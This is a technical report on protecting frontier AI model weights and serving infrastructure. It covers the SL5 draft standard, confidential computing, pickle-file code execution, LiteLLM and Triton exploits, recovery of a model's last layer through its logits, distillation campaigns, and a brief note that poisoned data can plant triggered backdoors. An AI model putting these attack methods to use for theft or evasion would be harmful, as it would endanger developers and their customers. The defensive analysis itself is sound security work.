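*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public design, and it is more ambitious. It is a first draft from the industry group that Thiergart co-leads. It places all systems with direct access to the most sensitive models inside "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated subnetworks within a larger network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into a model's internal workings take place inside an enclave. Other research, including experiments that the models themselves write and run, takes place outside it.

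Machines inside an enclave run only tested code with an approved signature, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must hold the draft's highest level of clearance. Hardware caps the outgoing data rate, so the limit should hold even if the developer fails to notice a theft.

The draft contains no figure for that cap. Thiergart and colleagues say developers should calibrate it to the model's size and their own threat model, and they list specific thresholds as an open question. They also say the cap assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by combining results inside the enclave and sending out only what is needed.

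These rules would change how developers train models across several sites. Each enclave must be in a single facility and may not connect directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules. One speculative option is to carry updates between sites once a day. A courier who takes 14 TB on a six-hour trip averages a respectable 5 Gbit/s or so, but accelerators that train together normally exchange data at every step.

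Serving a model to the public is even harder to accommodate, because the draft permits no external connections. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, and would poorly suit one whose income depends on serving that model to millions of people.

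### Protecting weights while accelerators use them

Encryption in storage and on the network still leaves the weights exposed in use, because an accelerator normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing protects them at this stage. With an accelerator that supports it, the process typically goes as follows:

1. At startup, the accelerator measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
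2. A key server checks this signed report, known as an attestation. It releases the decryption key only if the device is genuine and its firmware and settings are approved.
3. The weights pass through the host in encrypted form, and the accelerator decrypts them in memory that the host can't read.
4. The accelerator encrypts whatever it sends back through the host.

This addresses the weakness in ordinary key management, which gives an authorised host the key even if an intruder controls that host. The unpatched kernel flaw from the previous section also becomes less dangerous to the weights, though an intruder could still stop the job.

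In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic distinguishes two designs. In the first, the accelerator supports the protection. In the second, a protected area on the CPU connects to the accelerator. The second can work with a wider range of chips, but the developer has to secure the link and the accelerator in some other way.

Commercial products don't yet meet the SL5 draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a protected environment on the CPU to isolate memory and verify code. The draft calls for accelerators that can block the host's access on their own. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this, so a compromised CPU would not expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and must be designed into the chip from the start, so developers need to negotiate with manufacturers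 long before they buy.

Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, and academic research has shown that this matters. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and recovered keys that the processor used for attestation. They could then forge evidence that a workload was running under protection, including on NVIDIA accelerators that relied on the processor's report. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is unrealistic for a distant criminal but quite plausible for a bribed technician or a state that can reach the hardware in transit.

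Another gap is that confidential computing can verify which program is running but not whether that program is harmless. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which a compromised host arranges individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. They suggest that firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, or that the developer could combine many operations into larger units and verify that these can't leak data. They list as an open question whether either defence is feasible for real workloads.

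Adoption of confidential computing has advanced since mid-2024, when RAND described its use for weights as not production-ready. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 18% of organisations had the technology in production and 57% were running pilots. The consortium exists to promote the technology. The figures cover all kinds of confidential computing, so they don't show whether any frontier developer protects a large training run this way. Doing so would also require encrypting traffic between accelerators, at speeds far beyond those of an ordinary network.

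RAND proposes going further by protecting weights with a device modelled on the hardware security module (HSM), which banks and certificate authorities use to protect cryptographic keys. An HSM performs operations with a key on request but never releases the key, and many HSMs erase their keys if someone opens the case. A weight module would similarly accept prompts and return answers but have no command for exporting the weights.

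Scale makes this much harder. A conventional HSM does small calculations with keys of a few hundred or thousand bytes. A weight module for the example model would have to hold 2 TB and enough accelerators to run the model, so it would probably be a sealed rack with substantial cooling. Someone would have to repair it when parts failed. Researchers who need to change the weights or study their internal workings would also need a wider interface, and an attacker could try to exploit each added function.

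Specialists nevertheless take both ideas seriously. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The rankings show where experts want investment, not what is available. Developers can already buy accelerators with confidential computing, but the weight module is still a proposal.

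### Weight files that run code

The weight file can also be a means of attack. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, has traditionally saved them with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any Python function. Someone who alters the file can make it run a command as soon as a program loads it. This is a known property of the format that no patch will remove, and Python's documentation warns users never to load pickle data they don't trust.

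PyTorch added a safer loading mode, `weights_only`, which restricts the instructions a file can use to a short list needed for ordinary model data. In April 2025, a flaw in this mode became public as CVE-2025-32434, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It allowed a malicious file to run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0, available since January, had already fixed it. Normal patching works well here, provided the developer's inventory includes the copies of PyTorch inside its container images.

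A developer of closed models could get malicious files from two sources. Researchers download public models for comparison and may load one on a machine with access to internal systems. More seriously, an intruder who can write to the checkpoint store but can't log in to the training cluster could plant code in a checkpoint. After the next interruption, every node that loaded the file would run the code, giving the intruder control of the cluster. At nine interruptions a day, this would happen soon.

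Safer formats leave out executable instructions. A safetensors file holds only the length of its header, the plain-text header and the numbers, so the loader has nothing to execute. The loader could still contain an ordinary programming error, but someone could catalogue and fix it.

Switching the final weights to such a format is easy. Checkpoints are harder because they also record data such as random-number settings and the run's position in the training data, which training frameworks often save with pickle. A developer can move this data into a plain text format with some engineering work. The developer also needs to check any code that comes with a model, since some public models pair a safe weight file with Python scripts that the loader will run if the user agrees.

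### What a signature proves

A safe format prevents a file from running code, but someone could still replace the numbers in it. Cryptographic signing detects this. The developer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Before loading the model, each machine recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one bit has changed. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models this way.

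The size of these files is only a minor obstacle to hashing them. At 1 gigabyte per second, one process would need 33 minutes to hash 2 TB, but large models are stored in many pieces, which machines can check in parallel. If each of 1,000 nodes hashes its own 14-gigabyte slice of a checkpoint, the check takes about 14 seconds at the same speed.

Signing moves much of the risk to the private key and the system that controls its use. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour will normally sign it automatically. An intruder who has taken over the run can alter the weights before they are signed, and the altered checkpoint will receive a valid signature. The signature on last month's checkpoint also remains valid, so an attacker could substitute that file for the current one unless the loader also checks the version. The SL5 draft extends signing to the code that runs on accelerators,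 which makes it harder to take over the run.

A valid signature proves that the file is the one the key holder signed, but not that the model behaves well. If poisoned training data has taught the model a hidden behaviour, that behaviour is in the weights before anyone signs them, and every later signature check will pass. Finding it requires testing the model itself, and the tests may miss a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Signed records help with recovery if each one links a checkpoint to the data used up to that point. Staff who discover the poisoned data can then identify the last checkpoint made before it entered the run and restart from there.

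## Inference endpoints and the software that serves models

After training and signing a model, the developer copies it to the servers that handle customer requests. An ordinary baseline covers more at this stage than at any other, because much of the serving software is public. It has version numbers, CVE records and patches, and scanners can reach it over a network. But scanners can't recognise a malicious update on the day it appears, or flag a customer who extracts information about the model by querying it.

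### From request to reply

A customer's program sends a prompt over an encrypted connection, along with an API key that identifies the account. The request first reaches a gateway. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*, gateways forward each request to the appropriate model and often manage credentials, logging and usage tracking. Serving software such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Triton then groups the request with others and runs them on accelerators. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and the reply returns to the customer by the same route.

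| Place | Weights | Keys | Customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | None | Customers' keys, and often keys for other services | Prompts and replies in transit |
| Serving software | Readable while it loads the model | Credentials for fetching the model | Prompts and replies |
| Accelerator | In memory while the model runs | Normally none | Cached results from each conversation |
| Logs | None | Any that appear in recorded text | Whatever the operator records |

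An attacker therefore has to get past the gateway to a serving machine to steal the weights, but may not have to go that far to steal keys or customer data.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has the best-documented recent history of attacks. It usually runs at companies that buy access to models, where it provides one interface to more than 100 providers and can store a key for each. A frontier developer is more likely to put private code in front of its own models. LiteLLM still matters to the developer because the developer's researchers may install it, and because keys stolen from a customer's gateway give attackers access to that customer's account with the developer.

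### A takeover of Triton

Triton can run models from any major AI framework. It passes each request to a component, called a backend, that handles the model's framework. In the Python backend, one process receives requests and another loads and runs the model. The two exchange data through a region of shared memory whose name should stay private.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how three flaws could combine into a takeover by someone with no account:

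1. The attacker sends a specially crafted large request. It fails, and the error message includes the private name of the memory region.
2. Triton lets clients register their own shared memory so that large inputs don't have to cross the network. It didn't check who owned a region, so the attacker could register the private one and read or change its contents with normal requests.
3. By corrupting the data that the two processes exchange there, the attacker could potentially run code on the server.

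An attacker who completed the attack chain could steal the model, alter its replies, read customers' data or move further into the network. Wiz withheld the details of the last step.

The errors have nothing to do with machine learning, and the ordinary process for fixing flaws worked. Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a fix and three CVE identifiers on 4 August, 81 days later. An operator could find the affected servers by version number and upgrade them to 25.07. CISA's assessment from two days after the fix, reproduced by GCVE (2025), recorded no exploitation. It rated the main flaw as one that gave an attacker total control but whose exploitation could not be automated.

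Under CISA's 2026 deadlines, those ratings would mean that a public Triton server had to be fixed within 14 days, while one that counted as internal could be fixed at its next scheduled upgrade.

### Attacks on LiteLLM's flaws

CVE-2026-59822 came from a confusion between two kinds of credential. LiteLLM can connect AI agents to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Its MCP endpoint accepted either a LiteLLM key or a token meant for the tool's server in the same part of the request. If the value failed LiteLLM's key check, the code treated it as a token for the tool and let the request continue with an empty user record.

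Any text would therefore work, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attackers using a single letter. The flaw gave them access to connected tools, which might include source-code systems or internal databases. The security company Corgea points out that the flaw didn't by itself let anyone run code on the gateway. The fix allows the fallback only if every tool server in the request is set up to use such tokens.

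The sequence of events, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) and the scanner vendor Rapid7 (2026), would have been awkward for anyone who waited for a CVE record before patching:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | LiteLLM 1.84.0 fixes the flaw |
| 7 July | Wiz sees attackers exploit it on decoy servers |
| 8 July | The CVE record appears |
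| 2 September | CISA adds it to the KEV catalogue |
| 11 September | Rapid7 adds its entry for the flaw |

An organisation that updated its applications every month, as CIS asks, would have had the fix by the end of May, while one that updated only when a scanner raised an alarm could have stayed exposed through the summer. Wiz says attackers on open-source AI software often start from the published fix, before anyone has assigned the vulnerability an identifier, so regular updating protects against them better than matching software to a list of known vulnerabilities.

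An earlier LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, did let attackers run commands. LiteLLM's feature for testing a tool connection before saving it ran whatever command the user supplied. This required a valid key, but even the least privileged key worked. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 8 June and gave agencies two weeks to address it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Researchers then found that attackers did not need a key if they also exploited a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. An inventory that listed LiteLLM but not its dependencies would not have revealed exposure to the Starlette flaw.

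Attackers used the command flaw to install cryptocurrency miners on Wiz's decoy servers. They also made the connection test appear to succeed, so an administrator would see little sign of the attack. Because such a server may hold keys to every model provider a company uses, attackers could do more damage than mining cryptocurrency. Wiz also cites outside researchers who link the ransomware group Qilin to the combined attack.

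In October 2026 the security company Check Point published two more LiteLLM flaws. One let any user reach administrative functions, and the other let any user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to a server of their choice and collect the provider keys sent with them. Check Point told ITPro, in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, that both are well-understood types of error. Version 1.83.9 had already fixed them, so an organisation that moved to 1.84.0 because of the MCP flaw was protected before the details came out.

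### When the update is the attack

Unlike an accidental flaw, a malicious release contains code that an attacker added deliberately. It has no CVE record when people install it because nobody has discovered it yet. It also has the newest version number, so a tool that checks for outdated software will not flag it.

This happened to LiteLLM twice in 2026. On 24 March an attacker uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, the public repository where most developers get Python packages. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a server the attacker controlled. The two versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The company believes the attacker got in through Trivy, the security scanner it ran on its own code.

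On 25 March, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) pointed readers of a security mailing list to identifiers for the release, in advisories from GitHub and a database of Python packages. The identifiers help staff check whether they installed the release, but came too late to prevent installations the day before.

LiteLLM tightened its release process and began signing its container images. But on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, as LiteLLM later acknowledged. That version would therefore have passed a signature check.

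The company's analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, traces the attack to May, when someone accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal systems. Staff flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked that one. On 10 October an attacker used it to obtain a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code, and then stole two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had just relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other, so requiring two people did not stop a single intruder.

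The release stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes and received roughly 49,000 downloads, many of which may have been automated. Container images stayed up for over two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). They included the one tagged "latest", which many systems fetch by default. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. Removing the package was not enough, because the attacker might already have the credentials. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

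Pinning, which means installing an exact version that staff have chosen, would have helped. It protected the official container image in March. Waiting a few days before installing a new release would have avoided both attacks, but it also delays security fixes, so a developer needs a faster route for urgent ones. For the MCP flaw, a three-day delay would have made no difference, since Wiz saw the first attacks ten weeks after the fix.

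For a frontier developer, the main danger is the theft of credentials from a researcher's computer. Another tool can install LiteLLM as a dependency, so the researcher may not know it is there. If the stolen credentials give access to the checkpoint store, the thief can reach the checkpoints without exploiting another vulnerability.

### Servers left open

Some operators leave a gateway open to the internet with no password or with the default one. Version checks miss this, but an external scan can find it by connecting to the server and trying to get in.

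In February 2026, Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways it could reach from the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted the default master key, Expert Insights reports. Of those 294, 191 required no authentication at all. On versions before 1.82.0, anyone with the default key could take full control of the gateway's container with a single request.

Criminal IP, a company that runs a search engine for internet-connected devices, counted more than 2,000 exposed gateways in April. It searched for pages with LiteLLM in the title on port 4000, the software's default. Criminal IP treats every one as misconfigured because it holds that a gateway shouldn't face the internet. But its search didn't test whether the gateways required a key, and it would miss any gateway on another port. Wiz's count is the better measure of how many are open.

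Frontier developers probably account for very few of the servers in either count, so neither is strong evidence about them. The cause is common, though. Wiz lists Ollama, Langflow, Flowise and several other AI tools that ship without authentication, and a researcher can start one in minutes. Ordinary baselines already address this through inventories, rules against default passwords and scans from outside the network. These controls work only if the scans cover all the developer's addresses, including those in cloud accounts that a research team opened for itself.

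### Recovering parameters through the front door

All of these attacks involve a flaw, a stolen credential or a mistake. A customer can also learn about a model through queries that the developer permits. NVIDIA cites exposed logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, as an example of output detailed enough to help a customer do this.

At its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers, *h*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

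*z = Wh*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h* has only *d* entries, perhaps a few thousand. Every possible list of scores therefore lies in a space of only *d* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *d* lists from different prompts can work out *d* and then recover *W* up to an unknown linear transformation.

In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small commercial OpenAI models for under $20. Some services returned the probabilities of only the top few tokens but let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising one token after another into the top few, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores the attack needed. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block or hinder the attack.

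The attack recovered only one layer of the model. In the trillion-parameter example from the previous section, a last layer with 100,000 tokens and 16,000 entries per token would hold 1.6 billion parameters, or 0.16% of the total. The fix removed detail that some customers had used for legitimate purposes, such as measuring how confident a model was in its answer.

### Distillation copies behaviour

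In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. This doesn't recover any of the original weights, since the copy has its own and often a different architecture. Unlike a thief with the original weights, whoever makes the copy needs a reasonable model to start from and the computing power to train it, and may end up with a model that does well on the tasks the prompts covered and badly on others.

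Developers have reported large-scale distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract Gemini's reasoning. These are the developers' own counts and attributions, based on records that outsiders can't examine, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

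Volume alone wouldn't reveal such a campaign on a busy service. If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, the public service in the previous section would send out as much text in under four and a half hours.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, help only against someone with few accounts. With a cap of 1,000 requests a day per account, one account would need almost 44 years to make 16 million requests, but 24,000 accounts could make them in 16 hours. The reported campaign averaged under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could easily exceed, so a cap low enough to stop it would also prevent many businesses from using the service.

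Developers can also restrict what the model returns. Hiding its intermediate reasoning, or showing only a summary, gives an imitator less to train on but makes mistakes harder for honest users to diagnose. Withholding token probabilities has a similar drawback. Neither measure hides the final answer, which a customer has paid for and an imitator can still use.

The remaining option is to check who holds the accounts. A developer can verify identities and payment details, refuse customers in certain countries, and look for groups of accounts that send similar prompts or share a payment method. Rate limits work again if these checks hold each customer to one account. But the checks burden people who lack the right documents, live in a refused country or don't want their prompts linked to their names, as well as ordinary customers whose accounts resemble a suspicious group. Comparing prompts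 across accounts also means keeping and examining more customer data, which then needs protection too.

Stolen API keys weaken these checks because each key belongs to a real customer who has already passed them. Anyone who takes over a gateway can send requests in that customer's name, and the customer may not notice until the bill arrives.

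## How formal control standards are being extended to AI infrastructure

NIST's catalogue contains many of the measures that would protect model weights, but its baselines omit some of them, and others have blanks that each organisation must fill in. Several bodies are now making those choices for AI developers through overlays, which add to or change a baseline's controls for a particular setting. Most of this work is still in draft, and NIST had not published its planned overlay for AI developers by 20 October 2026.

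### Where the existing standards stop short

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. The comparison covered four NIST documents (SP 800-53, SP 800-171, the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI Risk Management Framework) and the Cloud Security Alliance's control matrices. It also covered ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, which commercial customers often ask their suppliers to meet.

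Many of the controls in these standards apply directly to AI training, even though the standards were not designed for it. The Foundation calls these controls foundational but found six gaps. The last column of the table adds a related control that SP 800-53 already contains.

| Gap | Why ordinary standards fall short | Related control in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Most of it stays inside the cluster, so defences at the border see little | SC-8(1), encryption in transit |
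| Management plane | One compromise can spread across the cluster | SC-7(21), isolation of system components |
| Hardware and suppliers | There are few vendors, so buyers have little leverage over security | SR-3(1), a diverse supply base |
| Checkpoints | Rules on integrity and access don't go far enough for portable copies of the model | AC-3(2), approval by two people |
| Detection and response | Enterprise monitoring may not keep up, and stopping a run to contain an intruder wastes computing time | SI-4, system monitoring |
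| Physical security | Few standards outside classified settings ask for enough protection against leaking electromagnetic signals | PE-19(1), emissions security |

Most of these gaps therefore don't need a completely new control. A developer can work out how an existing one applies to accelerators. That won't always be enough. A developer can't diversify its suppliers if only one company makes the part, and encrypting the accelerator fabric doesn't create a place to inspect its traffic.

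The Foundation also found that the field has no common vocabulary for events such as weight theft or the poisoning of a training run. It recommends a list of AI incident types with a response plan for each. Such a plan could specify who may stop a run after staff find an altered checkpoint, and how far back to restart it.

These findings are limited because they come from reading documents. A standard that never mentions checkpoints may still protect them through a general rule on sensitive data. Developers may also have closed some gaps privately, since the Foundation says they now either treat a training site like a traditional data centre or improvise their own controls. The comparison can't show which gaps attackers would exploit first. An authorised attack on a cluster that met NIST's high baseline would provide much stronger evidence.

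The Foundation also assumed a site with a single owner and a single tenant, used only for training, which leaves out developers who rent computing power in shared facilities. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, does consider shared sites. It describes a three-way trust problem among customers, who want their data kept private, model owners, who want their weights protected, and operators, who have to guard against malicious code from either. For example, if an operator doesn't clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left behind.

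### Three controls before and after tailoring

Many SP 800-53 controls have blanks to fill in. AC-3(2), for instance, requires two people's approval for whatever actions the organisation chooses. The writer of an overlay can tailor a control by filling in the blank, adding guidance or changing the requirement itself.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues keep NIST's wording intact and put their additions underneath, so readers can see what is new. They chose this format partly because organisations that already use NIST's controls can adopt it easily. The table paraphrases three examples.

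| Control | Ordinary form | As tailored in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two people approve the privileged actions that the organisation selects | The emphasis is on actions involving the most sensitive models or their encryption keys, and one approver must hold the highest clearance |
| CM-7(5), authorised software | The organisation lists permitted programs, blocks all others and reviews the list at an interval it chooses | On machines with direct access to weights, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively |
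| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | The organisation prevents the removal of information and tests this at an interval it chooses | Hardware caps outgoing data so that removing the weights would take impractically long |

A developer could satisfy the ordinary form of AC-3(2) by requiring two approvals for changes to its payroll system, even if it lets one engineer export a model. The SL5 version focuses on the weights, though it still leaves the developer to list the actions that need two approvals. It also calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. The second attack on LiteLLM, in which an intruder used two stolen tokens to start and approve a release, suggests that the two parts of the secret shouldn't be kept where one intruder can reach both.

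CM-7(5), which restricts systems to a list of permitted programs, changes more. An ordinary list may include Python because researchers need it, and Python can then run any script, including one that an intruder wrote. Under NIST's commentary, organisations may control individual scripts and libraries but don't have to. Thiergart and colleagues close this gap around the weights by requiring all code there to be signed, which also stops researchers from trying out quick fixes.

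NIST's commentary on SC-7(10) suggests techniques such as watching for unusual traffic, looking for hidden messages and using data-loss prevention tools. Unlike a hardware cap, most of these depend on recognising a theft.

NIST has tailored the same control very differently. The outline for its first AI overlay (NIST, 2026) applies SC-7(10) mainly to deployed models and to information that attackers might extract by using the application. NIST suggests that exfiltration may matter less during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. That is reasonable for a small model that predicts equipment failures, but wrong for a frontier developer, whose weights are at risk from the first useful checkpoint. An organisation could therefore claim to have tailored SC-7(10) for AI without limiting how fast its weights can be transferred out of its systems.

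### Six extensions compared

Three current efforts come from NIST: the overlays, a broader Cyber AI Profile, and Guo and Tomlinson's study of data centres. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps that matrix to SP 800-53. Two other efforts focus directly on model weights. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) covers protection against criminals and insiders, and the SL5 draft covers protection against the most capable states.

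| Extension | What it assumes | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays | A security programme and the moderate baseline are already in place | AI guidance for individual SP 800-53 controls | So far, controls for AI developers |
| Cyber AI Profile | The organisation uses NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | AI priorities for the framework's broad goals | Detailed settings for a training cluster |
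| Guo and Tomlinson | AI data centres resemble scientific supercomputers | An architecture, a threat analysis and possible remedies | Buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff |
| AI Controls Matrix | AI services share responsibilities among providers and customers | 243 clauses across AI services | A focus on theft of frontier weights |
| RAND's SL3 controls | The attackers are organised criminals and insiders | 262 controls against 31 highly feasible lines of attack | Defence against leading state operations |
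| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Existing high-security baselines will supply the other controls | 43 controls that need long preparation | Ordinary scanning, patching and inventory, for now |

The SL5 draft has far fewer controls than RAND's SL3 report because it lists only the parts that developers must start early, so the number of controls doesn't measure strength. Its 43 controls don't include RA-5 (vulnerability scanning), SI-2 (patching) or CM-8 (inventory). Thiergart and colleagues expect those to come from existing baselines, chiefly Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

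### NIST's overlays and the missing volume for developers

NIST began the overlays project in 2025. In its January 2026 outline, it planned an overview (NISTIR 8605) and four further volumes. NISTIR 8605A covers predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C AI developers and 8605D agents. NIST intended to publish drafts of the overview and 8605A by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

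According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project changed its name on 20 October 2026 to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The updated page lists controls for developers as a proposed use case only. The only overlay text it offers for download is the January outline on predictive AI, so the work appears to be behind schedule.

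That outline is a poor guide to what frontier developers may eventually get. One of its two example systems predicts when machinery will need maintenance, and the other screens job applicants. The outline also assumes a moderate impact rating, the federal category for systems whose breach would cause serious harm. Frontier weights better fit the high rating, which covers breaches with severe or catastrophic effects. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high baseline instead.

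The outline shows how NIST might adapt RA-5, its control for vulnerability scanning. Organisations would scan when they deploy a system, after significant changes to a model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on their own assessment of risk, with no maximum number of days between scans. They would also consider machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files. Scanning after changes would help a developer that scans only on a fixed schedule, since a new model can bring in new software between scans.

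Of the 11 controls that NIST works through as examples, RA-5 is the only one for which it fills in a parameter that organisations normally set themselves. The other ten receive additional guidance, but their requirements are unchanged. Six of the 11, including SC-7(10), are outside the moderate baseline, so an overlay of this kind would draw attention to controls that an ordinary organisation could skip. But an organisation could follow the guidance loosely and still claim to have adopted the overlay. NIST describes the list as incomplete, and later drafts may be firmer.

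NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader and covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It sets out the results an organisation should achieve, such as knowing what assets it has, and leaves the choice of controls to other documents. A security chief could use it to set priorities, but it offers little help with engineering tasks such as configuring a fabric manager.

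Guo and Tomlinson's draft study of data centres is more relevant to frontier developers. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* had proposed that NIST's Computer Security Division write a standard for AI data centres with the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Those two groups produced the draft, which was open for comment from July to September 2026. It compares AI data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, SP 800-234. The draft is not yet a standard, but it is meant to prepare for detailed guidelines.

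Guo and Tomlinson divide a data centre into four zones, for access, management, computing and storage. Later guidelines can therefore set different rules for different machines. For example, a customer-facing gateway needs defences against distillation, while a baseboard management controller (BMC) on the management network needs firmware protection. Guo and Tomlinson count firmware tampering among the most significant threats, because altered firmware can survive when staff reinstall the operating system or replace the disks.

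They also include silent data corruption, a threat that needs no attacker. It occurs when a defective processor returns a wrong answer without reporting an error. Signing the resulting checkpoint doesn't help, and staff may find it hard to tell a faulty chip from sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson suggest software checks, hardware screening and redundant data. A standard that covers only weight theft could easily miss this problem.

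### How much the AI Controls Matrix adds

The AI Controls Matrix extends the Cloud Security Alliance's earlier matrix for cloud services. Its 243 clauses range from general audit procedures to matters specific to AI models. Open Security Architecture estimated how well SP 800-53 addresses each clause, with an average of 74.4%. It rated 37 clauses as fully covered, 161 as substantially covered, 43 as partly covered and two as weakly covered.

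By this estimate, a developer that had implemented the whole NIST catalogue would have covered most of the matrix. No baseline includes the whole catalogue, so a developer that had met only a baseline would have more left to do. The percentages are also one website's judgement, and the average gives an audit policy the same weight as a control on model access. A developer would learn more from the 45 clauses with partial or weak coverage than from the average.

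Organisations can also choose their own controls. MITRE's *SAFE-AI* describes a method for this that combines NIST's standards with MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This suits companies whose AI systems differ widely, but it leaves more work to their staff and makes two companies' choices harder to compare.

### RAND's controls for SL3

RAND's 2024 report described its Security Levels through lists of measures, many of them broad. The SL3 report of August 2026 turns one of those levels into a framework of controls that a developer could assign to its teams and an auditor could check. Each control comes from SP 800-53, adapted for model weights.

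RAND designed the framework for developers to introduce gradually over six to 12 months. A developer starting from nothing would have to complete five to ten controls a week, which would be very fast for a large company. A firm that already follows a NIST baseline should have much less to do. The timetable is a design goal, and only developers' experience with the controls will show whether it is realistic.

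The narrower threat makes this speed more plausible. A developer can defend against criminals and insiders mostly with products and staff it can obtain now, whereas some SL5 measures depend on chips that don't yet exist. SL3 is therefore the more useful document for most developers in the short term, though not against espionage by a leading state.

The SL3 report also concentrates on weights. RAND has separately defined five security levels for algorithmic insights. These are the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, and they are harder to contain than weights. The SL5 draft does protect this knowledge, which is one reason for its strict rules on buildings and staff.

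### What SL5 requires years in advance

The SL5 draft is intended to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. Some preparations, including negotiations with chip makers, therefore have to begin long before that decision.

Thiergart and colleagues base their physical security rules on ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where intelligence agencies handle highly classified material. These rooms take time to build and generally have no windows, wireless devices or gaps in the outer shell. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow an authorised person inside. The racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielding that reduces electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their original power.

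Staff vetting would be much more intrusive than at an ordinary technology company. Every employee would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and those with the most access would be interviewed and closely monitored. Only people at the highest of five levels could enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

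SI-3 is a control for protecting systems from malicious code such as viruses and worms. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues also apply it to poisoned training data and other inputs designed to subvert a model. Outside data would stay in a separate staging area until automated tools had screened it, and people would review what the tools flagged.

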